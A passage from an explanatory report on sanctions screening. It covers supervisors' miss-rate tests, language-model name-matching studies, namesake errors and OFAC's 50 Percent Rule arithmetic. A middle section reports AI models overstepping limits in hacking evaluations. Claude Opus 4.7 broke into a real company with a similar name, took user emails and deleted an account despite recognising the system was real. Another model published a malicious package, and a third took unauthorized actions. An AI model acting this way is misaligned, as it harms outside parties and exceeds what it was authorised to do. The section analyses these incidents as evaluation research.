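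Other supervisors have published less detail. DNB judged that a third of the 31 Dutch institutions let too many listed names and transactions through. *Dutch banks not doing enough to track down Russian assets* (DutchNews, 2023) reports figures that Maarten Gelderman, DNB's head of supervision, gave on television. Banks found about 95 percent of the easy cases, though one found only 60 percent. The worst bank found 24 percent of the variant spellings. Gelderman gave the example of Putin, which is spelled Poetin in Dutch.

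Finland's financial supervisor tested 17 firms and published grades instead of percentages (FIN-FSA, 2026). Four firms were poor at detecting even exact names. When the testers removed or replaced a letter or changed a date of birth, the supervisor rated only seven firms good at customer screening and five at transaction screening. Firms that had outsourced the maintenance of their software did worse on both exact and altered names.

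The British figures are harder to interpret. The FCA reports that 90 percent of "alerts raised during testing" correctly identified the sanctioned party when names matched exactly, and 75 percent when the spelling varied slightly. Read literally, these figures measure precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, and don't show how many listed names produced no alert. But the surrounding text is about firms' ability to find listed names, which is recall. If the FCA meant recall, the miss rates were 10 and 25 percent, within the range that other countries found.

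Retesting suggests that banks can improve quickly. In the unnamed European country, the miss rate for altered names fell from 36 to 10 percent in three years. AML Analytics attributes such gains to better settings and list management and more attention from senior managers. The company has a commercial interest in showing that repeated tests work, and banks that expect another test of the same kind may adjust their systems to it. Progress was uneven, and one of six banks that the company followed still missed 48 percent of altered names in 2025, down from 76 percent.

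These percentages don't measure the share of real sanctioned payments that get through. The testers chose the names and alterations, and a listed person trying to avoid detection may choose alterations that are harder to catch. A hit in these tests means only that the software raised an alert. At Bank of Scotland, an alert appeared on the second day, and the payments continued for more than two weeks. But the tests also left out a bank's other defences, such as staff who know their customers, which may stop some payments the software misses.

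### How much language models improve the comparison

Language models offer a way to catch altered names with fewer false alerts. Allen and Hatfield, of the US Federal Reserve Board, tested how well these models distinguish real variants from lookalikes. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, covering ten countries. They compared each with an identical string, a variant of the same name or address, a similar string that referred to something else, and an unrelated string. They gave all 2,756 comparisons to each of eight models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon.

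The results are averages over matching thresholds from 80 to 95. The best older method cleaned the text thoroughly and then chose among several string measures. Compared with that method, the four larger models produced 92 percent fewer false matches and found 11 percent more true ones. The four smaller models found just as many true matches and cut false ones by 80 percent.

Cleaning the text removed much of the language models' advantage in finding true matches. On raw text, the models found about 40 percent more than the average of the standard string measures. After the researchers expanded abbreviations and removed punctuation, the models found about 17 percent more than the average and 11 percent more than the best older method. A company that can't afford to run a language model on every payment could therefore get a good part of the gain in true matches from 17 replacement rules for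 company names and 37 for addresses. But the models reduced false matches by about as much after cleaning as before.

The 11 percent is a relative gain. Since no system can find more than 100 percent of true matches, the older method found at most about 90 percent. Half of the true matches in the test were identical strings, which any method finds, so the misses must all have been among the other half, the variants. The older method therefore missed roughly a fifth or more of the variants, which is within the range that supervisors found for altered names.

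Raising the threshold made the older methods miss many more matches but hardly affected the models, because their scores clustered at the two ends of the scale. The choice of threshold therefore matters less for a bank that uses a model. However, banks rely on lowering the threshold to catch more matches, and doing so will recover very few of those that a model has wrongly scored near zero.

Allen and Hatfield's cascade, described earlier, sends a pair of names to a model only if the pair scores between 45 and 98 on a string measure. With the fastest large model, the cascade took 49 seconds to make 400 comparisons, while large models working alone took about 180 seconds on average. But the researchers chose both bounds by looking at results on the same test data, so the bounds may work less well on other names. The lower bound can also keep matches from reaching the model. "Алексей Райцин"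 and "Aleksei Raytsin" are the same name in Cyrillic and Latin script, but a computer treats all their letters as different, even those that look identical. A string measure would score the pair close to zero, so the cascade would reject it.

The study included no such pairs. All ten countries use the Latin alphabet, and the researchers left out personal names because many of those on OFAC's lists are phonetic transliterations, which they did not set out to study. The test would have excluded Bank of Scotland's customer, a person with a transliterated Russian name, for both reasons. GPT-4o, another language model, wrote the variants and the lookalikes. The researchers kept it out of the main comparison to avoid giving it an advantage, but variants written by one language model may still be easier for other language models to recognise than those that clerks, translators and evaders produce.

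### Results on records from real lists

Smith and colleagues avoided invented variants by using pairs of records that OpenSanctions had collected from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions, most of which its analysts had labelled by hand. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

```
F1 = 2 x precision x recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The table shows results with the researchers' standard prompt and no worked examples, alongside those of OpenSanctions' production matcher, the logistic regression described earlier. The last column is 100 percent minus recall.

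| System | Precision | F1 | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production matcher | 84.5% | 91.3% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.8% | 92.7% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 96.2% | 97.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 95.5% | 8.0% |

The production matcher has the lowest F1 in the table but ties for the fewest missed matches. OpenSanctions had set its threshold very low, at 0.15, because it would rather have analysts read too many pairs than miss a match. At that threshold, the matcher wrongly accepted about 62 percent of the pairs that did not match. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly accepted fewer than 3 percent, but it missed nearly 14 times as many true matches as the production matcher. F1 gives false and missed matches equal weight, which suits few sanctions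 screeners. A program that answered "match" every time would get an F1 of 87 percent on this data, because more than three quarters of the pairs are true matches.

Improving a prompt by F1 alone can make screening less safe. When the researchers used software to search for a better prompt, the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rose from about 94 to 96 percent, but the share of true matches it missed also rose, from 1.3 to 6.0 percent. The same happened with the DeepSeek model, whose miss rate rose from 0.7 to 2.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's miss rate improved only slightly, to 7.6 percent.

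Most of the models' errors involved different alphabets or trivial discrepancies. In 3.8 percent of the dataset's pairs, one side is in Latin script and the other is in a different script, so a system that ignored transliteration entirely would get about one pair in 25 wrong. The prompt emphasized contradictions, which probably led the models to give small discrepancies too much weight. Rejecting a match over a single digit is particularly dangerous in sanctions work, because dates of birth on the lists may be approximate and a clerk may have mistyped the customer's.

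Official lists don't always include alternative spellings of a name. Only 13.8 percent of the entities in the dataset have a recorded alias, so for the rest the software has to infer other possible spellings.

Several features of the test make the miss rates lower than they would be for difficult cases. One is that about 254,000 of the 581,000 true matches came from the automatic merges mentioned earlier. If a model got all of these right, its miss rate on the pairs that analysts had judged was nearly twice its overall rate, at about 14 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 2.3 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro and 1.0 percent for the production matcher. Smith and colleagues say that the automatic merges raise all the scores without changing the ranking, and they mark these pairs so that other researchers can leave them out.

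Some of the samples were also small. GPT-5.2 Pro compared only 800 pairs, about 615 of them true matches, and missed eight. With so few errors, its true miss rate on this dataset could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 2.5 percent, and its apparently worse performance than GPT-4o may be due to chance. Because most of the source lists are public, models may also have seen some of the records in training. Analysts labelled the pairs, sometimes from incomplete evidence, so a few of the apparent errors may be the analysts' own.

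F1 scores rose from 92–94 percent for models released in early 2023 to 98–99 percent for the best of those released in late 2025. Later models may well do better. But Claude Opus 4.5, one of the newest models tested, missed more true matches than much older models did, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will miss fewer listed parties. It has to measure recall with the prompt it intends to use.

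### From one comparison to the whole system

A whole screening system misses more listed parties than its matcher does. In the earlier example, candidate selection kept 95 percent of the true matches and the matcher recognised 99 percent of those. Suppose also that the vendor's copy of the sanctions list contains only 99 percent of listed parties, and that reviewers correctly confirm 97 percent of the true matches they receive. The system then stops

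```
0.99 x 0.95 x 0.99 x 0.97 = 0.90
```

or about 90 percent of the listed parties it meets. It misses one in ten, although the matcher itself misses only one in a hundred.

These rates are made up, but the supervisors' tests support the same conclusion. Those tests ran each name through a bank's entire software system, including its copy of the list and its candidate selection, and the systems missed 10 to 36 percent of altered names. Smith and colleagues tested only the final comparison, on pairs that an index had already found to have something in common, and did not study deliberate evasion. They conclude that future gains are more likely to come from candidate selection, clustering and the review of uncertain cases than from better comparison of pairs.

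The OpenSanctions records are also more detailed than those an agent is likely to see. Half of the entities have at least five fields filled in, and both records in each pair come from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. A payment message or invoice may contain only a name, an address and an account number, so a model that matches detailed records very well would have much less information to work with.

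OpenSanctions has begun using language models on its own data in a way that allows for their errors, as its *How LLMs are changing screening* describes. Ordinary name matching finds a likely pair, and two models assess it independently. One acts as an analyst and makes a decision, while the other acts as a senior reviewer and looks for reasons to distrust it. If they disagree, the pair goes to a person. Each type of list has its own instructions, such as a warning not to merge the splinter groups that call themselves the IRA.

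In one case, the first model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician because the name, birth month and ethnicity matched. The second disagreed because one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in the Gansu delegation, and a person took over the case. Some models have also been too strict, and had trouble matching a defence minister to a later record of the same person as prime minister because the jobs were different. A model that made this mistake while screening payments would miss a listed politician who had changed jobs since being listed.

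OpenSanctions has published examples of this process but no miss rate. The process protects only against errors that the two models do not share. If a transliteration is unfamiliar to both, they may agree on the wrong answer, and nobody will review it.

### Why nobody knows the rate in live use

Banks can measure their false matches because staff read the alerts and record which were wrong. A missed match produces no alert, so the listed party looks the same in the bank's records as an innocent customer. To calculate recall, the share of listed parties that screening catches, a bank would have to know how many of its customers and counterparties are listed, which is what screening is supposed to find out.

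When a firm's screening finds no true matches, that is weak evidence that it has missed no one. Of the firms that told the FCA about their automated or repeated screening in 2024–25, 95 percent had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98 percent had found none among the payments they screened. Most of these firms may simply have no listed customers. But suppose a firm has one who uses an altered spelling. If its software misses 36 percent of altered names, as the Swedish customer systems did on average, there is a 36 percent chance that the firm will report no matches.

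Firms tend to discover missed matches by accident or long afterwards. Lloyds found its customer while investigating another account, and Apple found SIS two years after the listing. Thirty-five percent of the suspected breaches that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved activity from earlier years. These reports give only a minimum number of breaches, because an unknown number remain undiscovered.

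Statisticians can estimate how much two searches have both missed. Suppose one screening system finds 40 listed customers and another finds 30, with 24 customers found by both. The second system has found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 percent. If it finds 60 percent of all listed customers, its 30 hits imply that there are 50 in total. Together the two systems have found 46, so both have missed about four. Bank of Scotland's PEP screening worked something like a second system when it caught a name that the sanctions screening had missed.

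The method assumes that the systems make their mistakes independently. But both systems are likely to miss a name with an unusual transliteration, which makes the estimate too low. Most firms also have too few true matches for a useful estimate, so a supervisor would need to combine results from many firms. Giving firms known names to find, as the supervisors did, avoids both problems, but the testers can only imitate real evasion. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority recommended in March 2026 that firms consider hiring outside testers for such tests, according to AML Analytics, which offers this service.

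How much an agent should trust an empty search result depends on the software's miss rate, which is unknown. In the earlier freight company example, 1 counterparty in 1,000 is listed. Suppose the company's software correctly returns "no match" for 95 percent of unlisted names. If it misses 1 percent of listed parties, a counterparty with no match has about a 1 in 95,000 chance of being listed. If it misses 36 percent, the chance is about 1 in 2,600, even though the agent receives the same "no match" result.

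## When two parties share a name

Most of the missed matches described so far arise because one party appears under two spellings. In a name collision, two parties appear under the same or nearly the same name. Better spelling comparison does not help, because the names do match.

A shared name can lead an AI agent to break the law in two ways. The agent may clear a sanctioned party using facts about an innocent namesake, and then pay the sanctioned party. Or it may mistake an unrelated party for the one in its instructions and act against it. In the best-documented example of the second error, from computer security, an agent entered a real company's systems in 2026 because the company's name was almost identical to a fictional one.

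### Clearing a party with someone else's details

The two Khalid Mehmoods whose records OpenSanctions' matcher scored at 0.98 are both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. One has an address in Lahore and a father named Muhammad Khan. The other has an address in Attock, in the same province, and a father named Haji Muhammad.

As Smith and colleagues point out, the two records agree on name, country and sanctions programme. But the matching country and programme are almost worthless as evidence, because nearly everyone on the same Pakistani list shares them. The men's identity numbers differ, which is enough to tell them apart as long as the software lets one strong disagreement outweigh several weak agreements.

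Both men are on the list, so treating them as one person would not immediately lead an agent to clear either. But if Pakistan removed the man from Lahore, an agent that read about the removal could mistakenly clear the man from Attock.

More often, the namesake isn't on any list. Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice from someone named Sergei Yurchenko, and the screening tool reports a possible match with a listed man born in 1971. The invoice has no birth date, so the agent searches the web. It finds an accountant with the same name who was born in 1990, and dismisses the alert because the birth dates differ.

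In the earlier worked example, a different birth date lowered the probability that a match on a common name was correct from 1.8 to 0.4 percent, low enough to dismiss the alert. The agent has in effect made the same calculation, but nothing shows that the accountant sent the invoice. If he did not, his birth date is no evidence about the man who did, and the probability should have stayed at 1.8 percent. A later auditor may not notice the mistake, because the file contains an alert, a comparison of birth dates and a sensible-looking reason for the dismissal.

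Companies can share a name too. An agent that searches for "Karsova Bearings" may find a respectable firm of that name with 20 years of accounts, in a different country from the supplier that sent the invoice. The agent can safely use those accounts only if something other than the name connects them to the supplier, such as a registration number that appears on both the invoice and the registry entry.

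### A real company with a fictional company's name

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests their hacking ability before release with capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, called the flag. In one exercise, which the testing company Irregular built, the flag was the name of a person who used a fictional company's chat application. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.7 in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration.

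In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed analysis of one run. For about 1,800 actions, the model worked on the intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. Over roughly the next 150 actions, it entered the company's systems, downloaded every user's email address, read private data and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

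The model made the same mistake about the same company in three other runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called this the most serious impact of the three incidents.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the firm's engineers usually check that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real company or website, but they missed this domain because it was obscure. Irregular also says that the instructions gave the model the target's internal network addresses along with its name. The model could therefore compare the addresses as well as the name, and the addresses did not match the real company's.

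Anthropic, however, says that the prompt did not state which systems were in scope or limit where the model could search. Both accounts can be true if the instructions gave the target's location without ruling out other systems. Similarly, an invoice often lists a payee's name and address without a warning against paying another company with the same name.

OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar error. In an Irregular exercise, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and an OpenAI model exploited the real website. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single scenario, so they provide little evidence of how often agents confuse namesakes in general. They do make it unlikely that only one company's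 models make this error.

Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but in most simulations the model presumably never came across a namesake. It is more useful to know how often an agent acts against a namesake after finding one, and Anthropic's experiments give an estimate.

### What the agent answered and what stopped it

The researchers first cut the transcript at various points during the attack, inserted a question and collected the model's answers. The model answered yes 89 percent of the time when asked whether the target was a real operating company, and 75 percent of the time when asked whether it had authorisation to access the system. In all other cases it was unsure.

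They also asked the model to divide its confidence among three explanations of what it was attacking. On average it gave 47 percent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27 percent to a system built for the exercise, and 25 percent to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

When the researchers asked more specifically who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model changed its answer and conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. In one exchange, it had just put the probability that it was authorised at 95 percent. After the more specific question, which added no new facts, it said it should have stopped as soon as it realised it had reached a real system.

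Those answers need some caution because Anthropic found that the wording of a question influenced them. A pointed question about permission may prompt the model to back down. Replays of key moments without any question provide stronger evidence. The model's written reasoning brought up who owned the system or whether the model had permission in only 1.5 percent of those replays.

Next, the researchers edited the transcript and restarted the model from that point, while another Claude model simulated the replies from the company's system. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 still acted on the target.

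| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further, for example by trying to change data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Domain record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs of each version. If there were 48, the domain record changed the total by one run, and the zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. The large drop after the notice is much harder to attribute to chance.

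The model already accepted that the company was real, so more proof of this made no difference, but it did respond to evidence about permission. This is worrying for sanctions work because a sanctioned supplier's invoice does not say that paying it is prohibited. The agent normally sees something closer to the unedited transcript, in which the name looks right and nothing forbids the next step. It could identify exactly which company it was about to pay and still not check whether the payment was allowed.

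The operator also cannot always supply the message that brought the rate to zero, because that message forbade access to the system in question. A purchasing agent is more likely to have a general instruction not to pay listed parties, which will not prevent a payment if the agent believes the payee is not listed.

A model can become less likely to follow even a clear instruction as a task goes on. The researchers ran a related test on Claude Mythos 5, which had caused a different incident. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder to stay within the task's scope was the last thing it read, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic reports the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 case.

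A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute also shows that telling an agent the scope of its task may not be enough to keep it within that scope. According to OpenAI, the institute's prompt identified the permitted networks and named several forbidden systems, but GPT-5.6 Sol still took two unauthorized actions involving outside services. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access without explaining how the model could use it.

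Newer Claude models held back more often when they found the company, though the improvement was not uniform. Anthropic took the transcript up to the point where Opus 4.7 first found the company and let other models choose the next step. Opus 4.7 held back about 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 a little under half the time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 82 percent of the time. Nearly all the models answered that the system was real, so they differed in how they acted on that knowledge. The test covers only one turn, and each model started from a long record of another model's actions, which may have influenced it.

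### Operational failure or recklessness

In July, Anthropic judged that its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the models' behaviour. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, then instructed them to attack a target. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looks real is not clear evidence of a mistake. Anthropic also saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

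This defence fits Opus 4.7 poorly. The same July report says that the model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but that this recognition did not make it stop in any of them. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic revised its view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. It now found two faults across the incidents, biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing) and recklessness (being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). Mythos 5 showed the worst bias, as it kept explaining away signs that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7's main fault was recklessness, because it accepted that the company was real and barely considered whether it had permission.

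Anthropic still maintains that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise and never tried to hide what they did. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been isolated.

Irregular gives a more forgiving account. It says the models mainly believed they were in a simulation, which conflicts with Opus 4.7's answers. It also argues that no particular model's capabilities or behaviour were notable, because the real site had weak security and most leading models could easily have exploited it. Weak security explains why the models could get in, but not why they tried.

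OpenAI wrote that its model mistook the real website for part of the simulated environment, but it published no experiments to support this. Anthropic had made the same kind of inference in July and later withdrew it. The OpenAI model may well have made an honest mistake, but a short incident report is not enough to establish that.

There is little outside evidence, and Anthropic ran the experiments on Opus 4.7 itself. It agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR's shorter *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report, and its reviewers did not have the wider access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such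 incidents to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and find out whether particular training runs reinforced it.

The evidence supports "no misaligned intent" if the phrase means that Opus 4.7 was not trying to harm the company. The model was trying to get the flag, and it attacked the company because it thought the flag might be there. The phrase is harder to defend if it means that the attack was an honest mistake about identity, because the model's reasons for the match were weak.

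One reason was that the company was reachable from the exercise network. But if that network was open to the internet, every other public website was reachable too, so this didn't distinguish the company. Once the model accepted that it had reached a real website, it also had reason to doubt the prompt's statement that it had no internet access.

The other reason was the name. The model found the company while searching for anything that belonged to the fictional one, so whatever it found was likely to have a similar name. The relevant question was how likely it was that some unrelated party, anywhere, would have that name too. Suppose an invented name has a 1 in a billion chance of coinciding with any particular domain, and that there are 300 million domains. The chance of at least one coincidence is then

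```
1 - (1 - 1/1,000,000,000)^300,000,000 = 0.26
```

or about one in four, even though a coincidence with any one domain is extremely unlikely. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever an agent searches the whole web for a supplier. It will often find a company with the right name whether or not it is the right company.

The internal addresses were evidence to the contrary, and the model could have quickly compared them. It had no person to ask during the run, but it could have stopped. The lack of an easy way to end the task may have contributed. In another incident, an internal research model lost contact with its target and looked for substitutes. When Anthropic replayed that transcript with an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of discovering that the target was down. Opus 4.7 might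 also have searched less widely if it had been free to report that it could not find the flag.

Under the US Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of the risk but were not. Neither recklessness nor negligence requires a wish to do harm. Opus 4.7's estimate of a one in four chance sounds like recklessness. Its failure to raise the question in 98.5 percent of replays sounds more like negligence, although models do not write down everything that influences them.

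Whether a bad set-up or a careless agent was to blame matters mostly for deciding what to fix. Isolating the test network prevents another incident of this kind, but a purchasing agent has to reach the outside world to do its job. If the model's carelessness about identity carries over to payments, no network setting will remove it. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to mount a cyberattack, and it has found that training on tasks with legitimate obstacles reduces biased reasoning. But an agent trying to finish an ordinary task could still pay the wrong Karsova because the name looks right, and nobody has published an equivalent experiment with invoices.

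### Innocent people with listed names

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat an innocent person as the listed one. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealership ordered a credit report from TransUnion, a US credit bureau, and the report included an alert that Ramirez's name matched a name on OFAC's list. The dealership refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name. The US Supreme Court recounts the episode in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

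TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained similar alerts. The Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over its matching methods. It ruled that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because their false alerts had stayed in internal files. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in dissent that TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate.

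Agents may make it harder to apply the Court's distinction between storing an alert and sending it. A clerk who doubts an alert can leave it in a file, but an agent might write it to a supplier database that other companies use, or give it to another company's agent as the reason for refusing an order. Either could happen without anyone deciding to send the alert.

People with common names are the most likely to be falsely matched. Suppose a bank has a million customers, none of them on a sanctions list, and screens them by name alone. If 1 in 2,000 people share a listed person's name, the bank will get about 500 false matches for that entry. If only 1 in 10 million share it, the bank will probably get none. The 500 people are likely to trigger the same alert at their next bank, since their names and the list will be the same.

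Naming customs make this burden uneven. In South Korea's 2015 census, more than one person in five had the surname Kim. People in Spanish-speaking countries usually have two surnames, but American forms often have room for only one. The alert on Ramirez referred to two listed men, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre and Sergio Alberto Ramirez Rivera. Their full names are different and fairly distinctive, but a system that keeps only the first name and first surname reduces both to Sergio Ramirez.

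In Pakistan, many people have no hereditary surname, so officials often use the father's name to tell two people apart. A foreign bank that does not ask for the father's name cannot use it to distinguish the two Khalid Mehmoods, and may need an identity number that it also did not collect.

Transliteration can make different names identical. The Chinese names 李伟 and 李薇 differ in writing and in tone, but both become "Li Wei" in the Latin alphabet without tone marks. Loose matching is also more likely to confuse short names. "Li Wei" and "Li Mei" differ by one character in six, so their edit-distance similarity is 0.83, which counts as a match at the common 80 percent threshold. People whose names come from the languages most common on OFAC's lists, such as Russian and Arabic, also have more listed names to be confused with.

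A company could spare most of these people by dismissing every alert that rests only on a common name. In the earlier example, this would be correct in about 98 percent of cases, but it would also let through every listed person flagged this way. An agent that learned from reviewers' past decisions might adopt this policy by itself after seeing hundreds of dismissals for a name and hardly any confirmed matches. Collecting a birth date or an identity number is slower but reduces both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

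### Test names that nobody else can register

Unlike banks, people who test agents can choose the names they use. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, since people register new domains all the time. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that this would address only one of the three causes Irregular had suggested. If the real domain already existed when the engineers chose the name, the original check missed it, and a check that overlooks obscure sites may miss it again.

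Another of Anthropic's incidents shows that such checks can fail even when a name is not in use. Claude Mythos 5 came across fictional instructions to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. A check for existing names would have found no conflict, because nobody had registered the name until the agent did.

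A safer test uses names that neither the agent nor a stranger can register. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, reserved some in 1999. Nobody can register a domain that ends in .test, .example or .invalid, and example.com is permanently reserved. The Task Force has also reserved blocks of internet addresses for documentation. If a registry has no reserved names, the tester can register the name first and publish a harmless placeholder.

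An address ending in .invalid reveals that the scenario is fictional, which can distort the results. In Anthropic's later simulations of such exercises, models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that something about the situation was fake. Testers can avoid this problem by buying ordinary-looking domains, but they need to keep renewing them for as long as the test is in use. If a domain lapses, a stranger can buy it and recreate the collision.

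Owning the exact name used in a test does not protect companies with similar names. In one of Irregular's runs, a model went from the first real site to another whose name was only somewhat similar, so testers still need to control which systems the agent can reach. Company names are harder to reserve than domains because each country keeps its own register. A tester who incorporates "Karsova Bearings" in Ohio cannot stop someone from using the name in Slovenia. A test of a payment agent therefore also needs dummy account numbers and a payment system with no connection to a real bank.

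## Companies owned by sanctioned parties but absent from the lists

Sanctions also cover companies that no government has listed, because listed parties own them. If Karsova Bearings were unlisted but belonged to a listed businessman, even a perfect name search would miss it. The Ohio manufacturer's agent would have to find out who owns Karsova and then apply the right legal test.

A change of name can make these companies harder to identify. The UK listed Huobi Global SA, a cryptocurrency company, on 26 May 2026. Huobi had renamed itself HTX. A week after the listing, OFSI confirmed that the HTX exchange was subject to the sanctions because of its ownership, according to Mondaq's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

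### What OFAC's 50 Percent Rule counts

The 50 Percent Rule blocks an unlisted entity if blocked parties own at least half of it. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), both direct and indirect ownership count, and the stakes of different blocked owners are added together. A company is therefore blocked if two listed people each own 25 percent of it, even if they have no connection to each other.

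In most sanctions programmes, the rule does not depend on who controls a company, so a listed person who runs a company but owns only 10 percent of it does not cause it to be blocked. OFAC still advises caution with such companies, because it may list them later or take enforcement action. A US company also may not buy from a listed person through an intermediary, regardless of who owns the intermediary.

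Even a company that knows who owns its customer can misread the 50 Percent Rule. Privilege Underwriters Reciprocal Exchange, a US insurer, had issued policies to Medallion Inc., a Panamanian company owned by the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg. OFAC listed Vekselberg in April 2018 but did not list Medallion. The insurer had documents showing the ownership, but it misunderstood the rule and continued dealing with Medallion. OFAC counted 39 apparent violations between May 2018 and July 2020, and the insurer settled for $466,200 in December 2023. An agent could easily make the same mistake by identifying the owner correctly but then approving a payment because the company's own name is not on the list.

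### Adding up a chain of companies

The word "indirectly" has a narrow meaning here. According to OFAC, a blocked person owns shares indirectly only through entities that blocked persons own 50 percent or more of. A stake held through such an entity counts in full, and a stake held through any other entity does not count at all. Software can apply the rule by working downwards from the listed parties:

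```
mark every listed party as blocked
repeat:
    for each company, add up the shares that blocked parties hold
    if the total is 50 percent or more, mark the company as blocked
until a full pass marks nothing new
```

Suppose a listed person owns 50 percent of company A and 10 percent of company B, and A owns 40 percent of B. Company A is blocked, so its whole 40 percent counts. With the direct 10 percent, blocked parties own 50 percent of B, so B is blocked too. Someone who multiplied the shares along the chain would count only half of A's 40 percent, get a total of 30 percent (20 + 10), and wrongly conclude that B is not blocked.

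Now suppose the listed person owns 25 percent of A and 25 percent of B, which each own half of C. Neither A nor B is blocked, so none of C's shares count and C is not blocked. If the listed person raised both stakes to 50 percent, the counted share of C would rise from zero to 100 percent. OFAC's published examples include both the 50-and-10 structure and the 25-and-25 structure.

An agent that multiplies ownership stakes can also refuse a payment that the rule allows. Suppose a listed person owns 45 percent of B directly and 49 percent of A, which owns the other 55 percent of B. Multiplying the stakes gives the listed person about 72 percent of B. But A is not blocked, so only the direct 45 percent counts, and B is not blocked. A cautious company might well refuse to deal with B anyway, but it should know that the 50 Percent Rule doesn't require it to.

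*COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a study of government powers over company takeovers, uses nearly the same calculation. It defines control by adding a person's own shares to those of every company the person controls. In one example, a person owns 30 percent of a company directly and controls another company that owns 31 percent, for a total of 61 percent. The study's test covers one controller at a time and requires more than 50 percent, while OFAC adds together the holdings of all blocked persons and applies its rule at 50 percent or more. Ordinary software can apply either rule without error once it has the shareholdings, so an agent doesn't need to do the sum in its own reasoning and is much more likely to fail because it lacks the shareholdings.

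### When part of the ownership is unknown

Suppose an agent can identify only some of a company's owners. Let b be the percentage that known blocked parties hold, counted as above, and u the percentage whose holders the agent cannot identify. There are then three possible results:

```
b >= 50        blocked
b + u < 50     not blocked under the 50 Percent Rule
otherwise      unresolved
```

If a listed person owns 30 percent of a company and the holders of another 15 percent are unknown, the blocked share cannot exceed 45 percent, and the agent can clear the company on ownership. If the holders of 25 percent are unknown, the blocked share could reach 55 percent, and the agent cannot clear it. A tool that treats unknown holders as unlisted without flagging it would report 30 percent in both cases. The three-way test follows from the rule's arithmetic. OFAC does not go into this detail but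 urges companies to do enough research to establish the relevant stakes.

The identity of one small shareholder high in an ownership chain can determine whether the company at the bottom is blocked. Suppose the listed businessman owns 30 percent of Karsova directly, and a holding company owns another 25 percent. He also owns 40 percent of the holding company. An unknown shareholder owns another 20 percent of it, which by multiplication amounts to only 5 percent of Karsova. All the other shareholders are known and unlisted. If the unknown shareholder is listed, blocked parties own 60 percent of the holding company, so its whole stake in Karsova counts and the blocked share of Karsova reaches 55 percent. If the unknown shareholder is unlisted, the holding company is not blocked and the blocked share of Karsova stays at 30 percent.

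An agent can deal with such gaps by running the calculation twice, treating every unidentified holder first as unlisted and then as blocked. If the result for Karsova is the same both times, the missing information does not matter. If the results differ, the difference shows which shareholding the agent needs to ask about.

### Where the UK and EU tests differ

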